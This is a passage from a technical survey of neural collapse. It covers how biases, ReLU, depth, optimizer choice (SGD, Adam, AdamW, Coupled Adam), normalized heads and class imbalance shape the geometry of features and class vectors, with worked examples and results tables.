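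To check this on real networks, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with SGD, Adam or L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. Their measures of collapse fell towards zero in all three cases, and they concluded that collapse does not depend on the optimizer. The theorem is narrower and concerns only the minima of a penalized loss. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* points out that AdamW applies weight decay separately from the loss, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not cover the common drift of class vectors under Adam.

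### The head's bias and the shared offset

With squared error, the common part γ can become useful. An example's targets are the K entries of its one-hot label, which average 1/K. The head has to produce that average, either through its biases or through a component that all the features and class vectors share.

Which of these is cheaper depends on the bias penalty. Solving the problem in Z and b, with half the squared distance as the loss, gives each of the K − 1 directions that separate the classes a singular value of 1 − c. The common direction gets

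γ = 1 − c − c/λ_b,

or zero if this number is negative. A weak penalty on the bias makes the number negative, so the bias supplies the whole average and the features have no offset. Without a bias, the last term disappears. The common direction then has the same strength as the others, and the class means form an orthogonal frame.

Massion and colleagues describe the full range, restating a theorem of Zhou and colleagues. The dot products of the class means are proportional to

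I − β 11ᵀ/K,

where β = 1 if λ_b is at most c/(1 − c), and β = c/(λ_b(1 − c)) above that threshold. They call this a shifted simplex frame: β = 1 is the simplex frame, β = 0 is the orthogonal frame, and centring turns every case into a simplex frame. The cosine between two classes is −β/(K − β), and the average over random pairs of examples, including pairs from the same class, is (1 − β)/(K − β). The table works this out for K = 10 and c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.25.

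| Bias penalty λ_b | β | Each entry of the bias | Cosine between classes | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.111 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.111 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.026 | 0.077 |
| No bias | 0 | none | 0 | 0.100 |

Tirer and Bruna, who proved the two extreme cases, also give the lengths of the class means. Without a bias, the squared length is K/(K − 1) times what it is with an unpenalized bias. The offset accounts for all of the difference. Once centred, the class means have the same length in both cases, so removing the bias shifts all the features without changing the distances between classes.

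Massion and colleagues extend the point to other ways of encoding labels. An unpenalized bias always equals the mean label, so W and H are optimized as if the labels were centred and there were no bias. If the labels already average to zero, the best bias is zero whatever the penalty. So in this model, a shared offset in the features comes from an offset in the labels that the bias has not removed.

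In practice a bias usually absorbs it. Papyan and colleagues used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ on most datasets, which is far below the threshold of 0.25 and would exceed c/(1 − c) only if c were below about 0.0005. With cross-entropy, γ is zero with or without a bias.

### ReLU and the smallest possible offset

Features that come out of a ReLU have no negative cosines between them, so they cannot form a simplex frame centered at the origin and must be offset from it.

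How much it needs follows from counting dot products. Let m be the length of the global mean, and r the length of each centred class mean. The K² dot products between class means, including each with itself, add up to K²m². The K products of a class mean with itself contribute K(m² + r²). If none of the others is negative, K²m² is at least K(m² + r²), which means that

m ≥ r/√(K − 1).

An orthogonal frame has exactly this minimum offset, r/3 for ten classes. A longer offset raises the feature penalty, so we would expect the orthogonal frame to be optimal. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) prove this for cross-entropy with non-negative features in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*. The optimal class means are at right angles to one another, and the class vectors align with the centred class means and sum to zero. Even in a perfectly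 collapsed network, then, the features have an offset that the class vectors lack.

Tirer and Bruna found the orthogonal frame in a different way, by adding a ReLU and another weight matrix to the squared-error model without a bias.

An offset does not harm classification if the head's bias cancels its effect on the scores. In the ResNet-18 networks of Zhu and colleagues, the length of b + Wμ fell towards zero during training, so the bias cancelled any effect of the global mean μ. We can't infer the length of μ from this result. In an orthogonal frame, for example, μ is perpendicular to every class vector, so Wμ is zero however long μ is.

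### What an average cosine of 0.9 requires

Suppose that the classes have collapsed, that their centred means form a simplex frame, and that the offset is at right angles to all differences between classes. Every feature then has the squared length m² + r², and the average cosine is exactly the ratio given in the first section, the squared length of the mean divided by the average squared length:

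average cosine = m² / (m² + r²).

For the orthogonal frame, m² = r²/(K − 1) and the average is 1/K. The table gives other values for ten classes. Its last column is the penalty on the features relative to the simplex frame.

| Offset length m | Average cosine | Cosine between classes | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simplex frame) | 0 | −0.111 | 1.0 |
| r/3 (orthogonal frame) | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
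| r | 0.5 | 0.444 | 2.0 |
| 3r | 0.9 | 0.889 | 10.0 |

The distance between any two class means is 1.49r in every row, including the last, which is the ten-class example from the first section. But an offset of 3r shrinks the gap in cosine between same-class and different-class pairs from 1.11 to 0.11.

The free-features model does not explain such an offset. Both losses have an optimum with an average cosine between 0 and 1/K, and an offset of 3r multiplies the feature penalty by ten without lowering the loss. Even the average cosine of 0.696 that Parupudi measured for E5-large would require an offset of about 1.5r, if its features had this structure. Very high cosines must therefore come from something the model leaves out.

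### The objection that real features are not free

In a real network, one set of weights produces the features of all the training examples. Súkeník and colleagues summarize two criticisms of the free-feature model based on this. First, gradient descent on a whole network does not follow the same path as gradient descent on free features. Second, the weight decay penalty for producing a given arrangement of features depends on the training inputs and need not match ‖H‖².

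The mismatch in penalties is especially large for an offset. The model penalizes an offset of length m once per example, for a total of (λ_H/2) N m². With the λ_H of Zhu and colleagues and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is 0.25 m². A network with a trainable bias just before its features can produce the same offset with a single vector of length m, whose penalty at a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is 0.00025 m², a thousand times smaller. The prediction of little or no offset is therefore less secure than the prediction that each class shrinks to a point.

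Zhu and colleagues tested the assumption of free features in two ways. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones, so that the images carried no information about the labels. Networks wide enough to memorize the labels still collapsed, and the wider ones collapsed more. They also trained ResNet-18 with penalties on the head and the features in place of weight decay on all the weights. Collapse looked similar, and test accuracy was 99.57% with the new penalties and 99.60% with weight decay on MNIST, and 77.92% and 78.42% on CIFAR-10. The random-label results show that features can behave as if they were free, at least on small images and in networks large enough to memorize them. They also show that a collapsed embedding can reflect little of its input, since images that share only a random label end up together.

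Súkeník and colleagues give a theoretical reply for networks with residual connections. They prove that as the number of blocks L grows, the global optima of such a network approach those of a free-features model. Their theorem about depth and collapse follows from this more general result. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller for many small steps than for one large step. Suppose that a network with one weight x per block has to multiply its input by e ≈ 2.718, and that each block multiplies it by 1 + x. With one block, x is 1.718 and x² is 2.95. With ten blocks, x is 0.105 and the squares add up to only 0.11. With a hundred, they add up to 0.01. A deep enough network can therefore move each training example to any position with almost no weight-decay penalty, which makes its features nearly free.

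The same theorem supports the prediction about the offset. In these networks, LayerNorm gives every feature the same length √d just before the head, so an offset leaves less length for the differences between classes. With an offset of 3r, the class vectors would have to be about 3.2 times longer to keep the same lead, which would increase the penalty on them. With cross-entropy, the best uncentred features therefore form a simplex frame. However, practical versions of LayerNorm often include a trainable shift, which the theorem's version lacks. This shift can add a common vector to every feature after the lengths have been equalized.

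The reply also concerns only global optima, which training may not find. The distance from collapse shrinks only as about 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many blocks. With a fixed weight decay, the result covers only blocks with one linear layer. When a block has two, as is usual, its effect is the product of two weights, and the total weight-decay penalty no longer vanishes with depth. Súkeník and colleagues then need a weight decay that weakens as blocks are added, and they describe a dataset for which collapse cannot be reached otherwise. They also assume that the input determines its label, which rules out ordinary next-token prediction.

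*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what keeps a layer steady at the end of training, without assuming free features. The noise in SGD's updates expands the features while weight decay contracts them. If the two effects balance, the matrices E[hhᵀ] and WᵀW become proportional, which in certain settings is equivalent to neural collapse. The derivation does not depend on the loss or the architecture, but it assumes that feature and gradient lengths vary little between examples and that the weights stop changing on average. Ziyin and colleagues expect the balance to fail in some layers, because small-batch updates never vanish completely.

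### Low-rank bias in deeper versions of the model

A more realistic model keeps the last L weight matrices and frees the features below them. The original model has L = 1. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, found that collapse is generally not optimal in such models with more than two layers and more than two classes. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result to cross-entropy.

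The cause is the way weight decay adds up across layers. When L weight matrices and the features multiply to produce a singular value s in the scores, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to s^(2/(L+1)). For L = 1, the penalty is proportional to s. For large L, it barely depends on s as long as s is not zero, so the total penalty is nearly proportional to the number of nonzero singular values. That number is the rank of the score matrix, which is high for a simplex frame (K − 1).

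Garrod and Keating compare the simplex frame with an arrangement that groups the classes into pairs. The two class means in a pair point in opposite directions, and different pairs lie at right angles. The correct class's score exceeds its partner's by 2α and every other class's by α, so the training loss is slightly lower than for a simplex frame in which it exceeds every other score by α. Ten classes need only five directions, each with a singular value of 2α. The table gives the penalty of both arrangements for ten linear classes, as a multiple of the penalty for one singular value of size α.

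| Weight matrices L | Simplex frame | Paired classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.7 |

With one weight matrix, the simplex frame is better, consistent with the theorem of Zhu and colleagues. With two or more, the pairs are better in both respects. Garrod and Keating prove that a collapsed solution is never the global optimum of the linear model if K is at least 4 and L is at least 3, or if K is at least 6 and L is 2. With ReLU between the layers, their proof requires at least ten classes and five weight matrices, or more than sixteen classes and four weight matrices, along with a technical assumption about the global mean.

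Low-rank bias concentrates the variance of embeddings in fewer directions but does not give them a shared offset. The paired class means still sum to zero, and their participation ratio is 5 instead of 9. The average cosine between different classes is −1/9, as for any ten centred vectors of equal length, but the individual cosines are −1 or 0. The rank can fall as low as two, because any number of class means can sit at different points of a circle centred at the origin, and each will have a larger dot product with itself than with any other. The correct class can therefore still have the highest score. Garrod and Keating show that, as L grows with sufficiently weak weight decay, all but at most two singular values of the best score matrix become negligible.

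They also found low-rank solutions in trained networks. They trained a ResNet-20 with a three-layer linear head and penalties on the head and its input features. Its average class scores had four singular values above 10⁻⁶ on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, whereas a simplex frame would have nine. A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary weight decay on all parameters also ended with low-rank features. Its weight decay was 10⁻², twenty times the value that Papyan and colleagues used on that dataset, and stronger weight decay favours low rank.

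Residual connections remove the problem in theory, but collapse is also common in networks without them, such as VGG. Garrod and Keating offer an explanation for why gradient descent reaches collapsed solutions when better ones exist. If weight decay is weak, some collapsed solutions of the deep linear model are points where the gradient is zero and the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction, so gradient descent can settle at them. In the original model, some direction lowers the loss from every point that is not optimal.

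The width of the layers affects how often this happens. Many settings of the weights produce the same scores, and the number of dimensions in which they can vary grows with width, faster for collapsed solutions than for rank-r ones. The ratio of the number for a collapsed solution to the number for a rank-r solution starts below 1 and approaches (K − 1)/r in very wide networks. For ten classes and the paired arrangement, this limit is 1.8. In simulations with ten classes, collapse was unlikely in narrow models and became more frequent as width increased or weight decay weakened. Weak weight decay also makes the difference in loss between the two solutions very small.

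This fits the networks of Papyan and colleagues, whose features typically had many more dimensions than there were classes and whose weight decay was weak. Garrod and Keating acknowledge that it is a heuristic. Counting dimensions does not give the probability of reaching a solution, and low-rank solutions still appeared in their simulations at widths where the ratio was above 1. They suspect that a full explanation must include the starting weights, which may already bias the scores towards a simplex before the penalties have much effect.

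## The choice of optimizer: SGD, Adam and AdamW

The free-features model identifies the arrangements with the lowest penalized loss, but which one a network reaches also depends on the optimizer. For the class vectors, much of that dependence follows from one identity. For an example with feature h, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class vector w_k is

(p_k − y_k) h,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Both the p_k and the y_k add up to 1, so the gradients of the K class vectors add up to zero. The identity restates a fact from the first section, that adding the same vector to every class vector doesn't change the loss. With squared error it fails unless the scores happen to add up to 1.

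Without weight decay, SGD keeps the sum of the class vectors at its starting value, because their gradients sum to zero. Momentum doesn't change this, because it only averages those gradients. A weight decay of λ multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, the sum halves about every 35 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. If the decay term also passes through a momentum of 0.9, the sum halves about every 3.5 epochs.

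Adam does not preserve the sum. For every weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient (the first moment) and of the squared gradient (the second moment), and divides the first by the square root of the second. As a result, weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large gradients. Without averaging, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly η against the sign of its gradient.

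Suppose three classes have collapsed to the features (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), which form a simplex frame. The class vectors start at zero, so every probability is 1/3. The table gives the first step of each class vector, up to a constant factor.

| Class vector | SGD | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| w_1 | (2, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| w_2 | (−1, 2, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| w_3 | (−1, −1, 2) | (−1, −1, 1) |
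| Sum | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, −1) |

The SGD steps sum to zero. Sign descent cuts each 2 to a 1, so the negative entries outweigh the positive ones and all three vectors drift in the same direction. The signs stay the same at later steps, so the drift continues. Subtracting the average step, (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3), turns the right-hand column into multiples of the middle one, so the only damage in this example is an offset shared by all three vectors.

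### Weight decay inside and outside the gradient

Weight decay can counteract the drift, but with Adam the effect depends on how the decay is applied. Adam in its original form uses coupled weight decay, which adds the decay term λW to the gradient of the loss and rescales the total. AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which rescales only the gradient of the loss and then shrinks the weights separately. The two methods are identical for SGD without momentum.

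When weight decay is included in the gradient, training converges where the loss gradient equals −λW. The loss gradients of the class vectors add up to zero, so the class vectors must too. AdamW applies the decay outside the gradient, so training converges where the rescaled gradient equals −λW. The rescaled gradients generally don't add up to zero, so the class vectors generally don't either.

*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* develops this into theorems about a new measure, NC0, which is based on the length of the summed class vectors. A simplex frame sums to zero, so NC0 must vanish if NC2 and NC3 both hold. For SGD, NC0 decays exponentially with either kind of weight decay, whatever layers precede the head. The theorems for sign descent fix the features at a simplex frame and train only the head. With decoupled decay, the squared length of the sum, divided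 by K, rises from zero to (K − 2)²/λ². With coupled decay it rises at first, but falls back to zero if the learning rate decreases on a suitable schedule. (The paper's summary table has these last two results the wrong way round, but its abstract, text and proofs agree on this version.)

With decoupled weight decay, each class vector ends up with 1/λ in its own coordinate and −1/λ in all the others. The cosine between two such vectors is (K − 4)/K, which is −0.33 for three classes, 0.6 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. This doesn't depend on λ, so stronger decay shortens the class vectors without changing the angles between them. Centring them still gives a perfect simplex frame.

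The size of this effect depends on how the features line up with the coordinate axes. Four classes can also form a simplex frame at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each coordinate then has two positive and two negative entries of equal size, so sign descent produces no drift. The theorem's alignment is still a reasonable model of some ReLU networks, because the gradients have the same pattern of signs if each class has its own active unit.

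### Evidence from 3,888 training runs

The same researchers tested the theory on two small convolutional networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, with MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They used SGD, Adam and Signum (sign descent on an average of recent gradients), each with both kinds of weight decay. Combining these with three learning rates, six momentum values and six decay strengths gave 3,888 runs of 200 epochs each. The researchers kept only the roughly 2,500 runs that reached 99% training accuracy. Follow-up tests brought the total number of runs above 3,900.

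The table shows the final values for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST in one setting. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

| Optimizer | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGD | decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
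| Signum | decoupled | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

NC0 started at about 1.75. It fell almost to zero with SGD and by 81% with Adam, but tripled with AdamW. With decoupled weight decay, SGD reduced it by only 69%. This fits the theory, since the sum still shrinks, but without the speed-up from momentum.

The researchers also tested whether too little training or too little decay could explain AdamW's result. Extending training to 2,000 epochs improved NC1 and NC2 for some decay strengths but hardly affected NC0 or NC3. Decay strengths of up to 10, compared with at most 0.5 for Adam, did not close the gap between the two optimizers either. In another test, on MNIST, they mixed coupled and decoupled decay while keeping the total at 0.0005. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly as the coupled part grew, while validation accuracy hardly changed.

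In the best FashionMNIST run with AdamW, the features collapsed but did not match the class vectors. This supports a narrower claim than the abstract's conclusion that neural collapse cannot emerge under AdamW. Among the runs with the lowest NC3 for each optimizer, the AdamW run had an NC1 of 0.01 and an NC2 of 0.14, as good as or better than the SGD and Adam runs. By the conversion used for balanced classifiers above, that NC2 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 8.8 out of 9 for the class means. The mismatch between features and class vectors showed in the run's NC0 of 8.09 and NC3 of 0.49.

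An NC3 of 0.49 also limits how large the offset can be. The reported values appear to be plain distances between W and the matrix of centred class means, after both are scaled to length 1. At a distance D, the cosine between the two matrices is 1 − D²/2. The centred means have no common component, so the offset can account for at most 1 − (1 − D²/2)² of the head's squared length. This limit is 23% for the best AdamW run and 52% for the AdamW run in the table. If the class vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine between them is at most 0.23 in the best run and 0.52 in the run in the table.

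Whether such a network counts as collapsed depends partly on how collapse is defined. The researchers criticize earlier work by Harun and colleagues for reporting collapse under AdamW with NC3 values around 0.5. But the offset has no effect on any predicted probability, and centring the class vectors before measuring NC3 would remove it. The result is most useful as a finding about the geometry of class vectors. It doesn't contradict the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, who tested Adam but not AdamW.

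For stored embeddings, the features matter more than the class vectors, and an offset shared by all the class vectors doesn't affect the features through the loss. The gradient with respect to a feature is the sum of (p_k − y_k) w_k over all classes, and any vector common to all the w_k cancels out because the coefficients p_k − y_k sum to zero. AdamW might still give the features an offset by rescaling gradients in earlier layers, but NC0 doesn't measure offsets in the features.

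In practice, neural collapse seems to require some weight decay. After 2,000 epochs of SGD without it, a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST still had an NC1 of about 0.2 and an NC3 of about 0.7. The best run with weight decay reached 0.02 and 0.13 in 200 epochs. Too much weight decay can also prevent collapse. When Rupa trained fully connected networks on MNIST using Adam with coupled decay, all nine runs with a decay between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ collapsed after the switch to squared error. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, all three runs stalled with a within-class variance of about 3% of the between-class variance.

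There is less evidence from larger networks. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same gap between Adam and AdamW. In a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with both optimizers, NC0 rose and then fell as weight decay increased. The most accurate of these transformers was trained with AdamW and reached 83.67% test accuracy.

### Token embeddings and Coupled Adam

The drift can be larger in language models, because they have tens of thousands of classes and token frequencies differ enormously. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, attribute the anisotropy of token embeddings to Adam's second moment. Their models use weight tying, so each token's input embedding is also its class vector.

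Their derivation starts from the zero-sum identity. The first moments of all the class vectors add up to zero, just as the gradients do. Adam then divides each one by the square root of its own second moment, and the results no longer cancel unless the second moments are equal. To find out how they differ, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk split the expected squared gradient of token i into two parts:

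f_i × E[(1 − p_i)² | i is correct] + (1 − f_i) × E[p_i² | i is not correct],

times the expected square of h, where f_i is the token's share of the training text. In checkpoints from three models, the first expectation was unrelated to frequency and the second was proportional to it. Both parts therefore grow in proportion to f_i. Direct measurements of the second moment agreed, with a linear fit on frequency explaining 85% of the variation on average. For a token that is 100 times rarer, Adam thus multiplies the gradient by a factor ten times larger.

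A vocabulary of three tokens shows how this can produce drift. Assume the model gives each token probability 1/3 and every context has the same feature h. The steps in the table are multiples of h, and those in the last column are divided by the square root of the expected squared gradient.

| Token frequency | SGD step | Adam step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.57 | +0.88 |
| 9% | −0.24 | −0.65 |
| 1% | −0.32 | −0.96 |
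| Sum | 0 | −0.72 |

SGD moves the common token's embedding towards h and the other two embeddings away from h by the same total amount. Adam enlarges the steps of the rarer tokens more than those of the common one, so the average embedding moves away from h.

Coupled Adam changes one line of the algorithm. It replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary, separately for each coordinate. All tokens then have the same effective learning rate, and the updates from the output layer cancel again. The other weights in the model still use ordinary Adam.

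Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared ordinary Adam with Coupled Adam in models with 125 million, 355 million and 760 million parameters, trained on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens with three random seeds each. They also trained models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, once per setting. The table gives some of the results, with ordinary Adam before the arrow and Coupled Adam after it. Relative offset is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average embedding length. Word similarity is the correlation (times 100) between embedding cosines and human ratings of word pairs.

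| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative offset | Isotropy score | Word similarity | Test loss | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 20B | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.83 | 5 → 57 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6% → 35.0% |
| 760M | 20B | 0.73 → 0.01 | 0.28 → 0.94 | 3 → 58 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 38.5% → 39.2% |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 55 → 66 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1% → 44.1% |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 54 → 67 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0% → 49.2% |

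The effect on offset is clear. If the embeddings have similar lengths, a relative offset of 0.82 means an average cosine of about 0.67, while an offset of 0.03 means an average near zero. Word similarity improved in every setting. The benefits for language modeling are less certain. When trained on about the amount of data considered optimal for their size, both large models did worse with Coupled Adam. With four times as much data they did slightly better, but a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 in loss between single runs is too small to rely on. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suggest that the large models needed more data because their batches were five times larger, which meant fewer updates for the same amount of text.

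The isotropy score, which comes from Mu and Viswanath, also depends on the length of the vectors. In another experiment, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk multiplied the averaged second moment by powers of two, from 1/32 to 32, which changed the size of the embedding steps. Across these 125-million-parameter models, the score ranged from 0.97 to 0.01, but the relative offset never exceeded 0.06, the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99, and word similarity between 55 and 58. The score dropped mainly because larger steps made the embeddings longer. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean a large relative offset or a worse model.

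Using SGD for the embeddings alone supports the same conclusion. With a tuned learning rate, SGD gave a nearly perfect isotropy score of 0.98 at 20 billion tokens, but its loss was 3.00, compared with 2.97 for Coupled Adam. Evidently, an optimizer that adjusts its step size still has an advantage, so removing the offset is not the only thing that matters.

### How far the parallel holds

The results for image classifiers and language models rest on the same identity, and in both cases Adam's rescaling breaks the cancellation, but the source of the unequal rescaling differs. Differences in token frequency can add to the drift but aren't necessary for it. The image datasets had balanced classes, and if second moments depended only on frequency, these classes would have had equal second moments and their vectors would not have drifted. In the three-class example above, the second moments differ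 because of the features, since a coordinate in which one class has a large gradient gives the others small ones.

Coupled Adam would remove the drift in that example too. The mean squared gradient in each coordinate is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, so Coupled Adam divides every class vector's SGD step by √2, and the steps still sum to zero. Neither study tested this on an image classifier.

The remedies also act at different points, despite their similar names. Coupled *weight decay* pulls the class vectors back after they drift, whereas Coupled *Adam* equalizes the steps so that the output layer causes no drift. The language-model experiments provide little evidence about coupled weight decay, because Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk applied no weight decay to the embeddings. Without decay to pull the mean back, its length in the 125-million-parameter model grew from 1.10 after training on 5 billion tokens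 to 2.14 after 20 billion.

With weight tying, which image classifiers don't use, a token's vector also receives gradients from its role as an input, and these need not add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that this explains the offset that remains with Coupled Adam, such as the 0.14 in the largest run, but they did not train untied models to check.

### Normalized heads

Another approach is to change the loss so that it depends on a shared offset. A normalized head scales every feature and class vector to length 1 and has no biases, so the score of a class is the cosine between its vector and the feature, divided by a constant temperature τ. Adding a long common vector to all the class vectors would make their cosines with any feature nearly equal, which would raise the loss.

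Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, advocate such heads for a different reason. They argue that ordinary cross-entropy training seldom reaches full collapse because it doesn't fix the lengths of the features and class vectors. Doubling the features and halving the class vectors leaves the scores unchanged, and lowers the penalty if weight decay applies only to the head. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss without improving the angles. The penalties in the free-features model prevent this, but they need tuning. The argument is weaker for networks with weight decay in every layer, because that also discourages long features.

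Koromilas and colleagues compare three losses with normalized heads. NormFace, from 2017, is ordinary cross-entropy on the cosines, so each example's own class competes with the other classes. Their first new loss, NTCE, reverses the comparison. For example i with class y, it is

−log [ exp(cos(w_y, h_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(w_y, h_j)/τ) ],

where j runs over all the examples in the batch. A batch usually contains more examples than there are classes, so each class vector has more features to move away from. But the sum also includes other members of class y, and the loss pushes these away from their own class vector. The second new loss, NONL, leaves them out of the sum.

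In the free-features model with balanced classes and d at least K, every global minimum of all three losses is collapsed. At these minima, the features have no shared offset, as with penalized cross-entropy, but ReLU features cannot form this arrangement.

To test the losses, Koromilas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it. They measured the spread of the class means by effective rank, which, like the participation ratio, equals r when r directions carry equal weight. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 and accuracy on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, a simplex frame has an effective rank of 99. Mismatch is the average squared distance between a feature and its class vector.

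| Loss | Effective rank of class means | Mismatch | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.1 | 0.83 | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| NormFace | 96.2 | 0.01 | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| NTCE | 99.0 | 0.01 | 72.9% | 76.7% |
| NONL | 99.0 | 0.01 | 73.6% | 76.5% |

Ordinary cross-entropy left the class means far from evenly spread, so the variance between classes was more concentrated than in a collapsed network. With ten classes the gap almost disappeared, at 8.6 compared with 9.0. The new losses also reached cross-entropy's final values on four of five collapse measures in under 7.5% of the iterations.

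The evidence for NC1 is less direct. Koromilas and colleagues measure it partly by the effective rank of the scatter within each class, which fell from 96.4 to 11.4 on CIFAR-100 with NONL. Effective rank measures the shape of the scatter, not its size, so a class can shrink towards a point while its effective rank stays the same. The average squared distance between members of a class is better evidence, and it fell from 1.05 to 0.06.

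They also attribute gains on new tasks to the collapsed geometry. A linear classifier on NONL features averaged 70.7% over eight datasets, compared with 67.0% for cross-entropy. One of their baselines complicates this explanation. A network with its head fixed in advance as a simplex frame came much closer to collapse than cross-entropy did, with class means of effective rank 94.8 on CIFAR-100, but it averaged only 54.6% on the new tasks.

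## Training sets with unequal class sizes

When some classes have many more examples than others, each class in the free-features model still shrinks to a point, but the symmetry argument for the simplex frame no longer applies and the positions of the points change.

### Minority collapse

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied a version of the free-features model that has no biases and limits the lengths of the vectors instead of penalizing them. It minimizes the average cross-entropy of the scores W h_i subject to

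(1/K) Σ_k ‖w_k‖² ≤ E_W,  (1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_{i in class k} ‖h_i‖² ≤ E_H,

where n_k is the number of examples in class k. There are K_A frequent classes with n_A examples each and K_B rare classes with n_B each. The imbalance ratio is R = n_A/n_B.

Fang and colleagues solved the model numerically for ten classes and found that the class vectors of the rare classes move closer together as R grows. Above a finite threshold of R, these vectors become identical, which they call minority collapse. The head then gives every rare class the same probability, whatever the input. This happens because frequent classes make up most of the average loss, so the loss is lowest when the limited vector length is used to separate those classes.

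Their theorem is weaker than this numerical result. It assumes that the dimension is at least K and that K_A and K_B stay fixed. For any two rare classes k and k′, it then proves that

w_k − w_k′ → 0 as R → ∞

at every global minimum. It does not prove that the vectors coincide at any finite ratio.

To test whether real networks behave this way, the researchers trained VGG and ResNet-18 on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, keeping three, five or seven of the ten classes at full size. The average cosine between rare class vectors rose to 1 once R was large enough. For ResNet-18 with seven frequent classes, R had to reach 3,000 on FashionMNIST (two images per rare class) and 5,000 on CIFAR-10 (one image per rare class). The model's threshold closely matched the one observed in the VGG13 networks on CIFAR-10, although the researchers had set E_W and E_H from the trained networks' own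 weights.

A network with merged rare classes can't reach zero training error, so strictly speaking it never enters the terminal phase, but the errors are easy to miss. With seven classes of 6,000 images each and three classes of 6 images each, the rare classes make up 0.04% of the data, and a network that got all of them wrong would still pass the 99.9% accuracy test that Papyan and colleagues used.

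### The threshold

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for the version with penalties. A short calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that all K_B rare classes have the same scores, and pull them apart by raising each one's correct score by ε and lowering all the rare scores by ε/K_B. To first order, the average loss falls by

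ε (K_B − 1) n_B/N.

The change adds K_B − 1 singular values of size ε√n_B to the score matrix, so the penalty rises by

ε (K_B − 1) √(λ_W λ_H n_B).

Separating the rare classes is therefore worthwhile only if n_B > N² λ_W λ_H. For fixed n_B and penalties, Hong and Ling write the condition for merging as

R ≥ (1/K_A) (1/√(λ_W λ_H n_B) − K_B).

When five CIFAR-10 classes keep all their images, the other five merge if they have fewer than about 64 images each. This threshold assumes the penalties that Zhu and colleagues used in one experiment (0.01 and 0.00001). The features merge along with the class vectors, so someone who stored these embeddings could not tell the rare classes apart.

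Hong and Ling tested the formula on ResNet-18 with five CIFAR-10 classes of 500 images each and five of 100 each. The formula predicted that the rare classes would merge at √(λ_W λ_H) = 0.0033, and they did. In a second test, with √(λ_W λ_H) fixed at 0.005, it correctly predicted that they would merge at a class-size ratio of only 3. The conditions favoured the theory, because Hong and Ling penalized the head and features directly and switched off ordinary weight decay. The theory was less accurate for the merging of all ten classes, which it predicted at 0.0075 but which had already happened at 0.0069.

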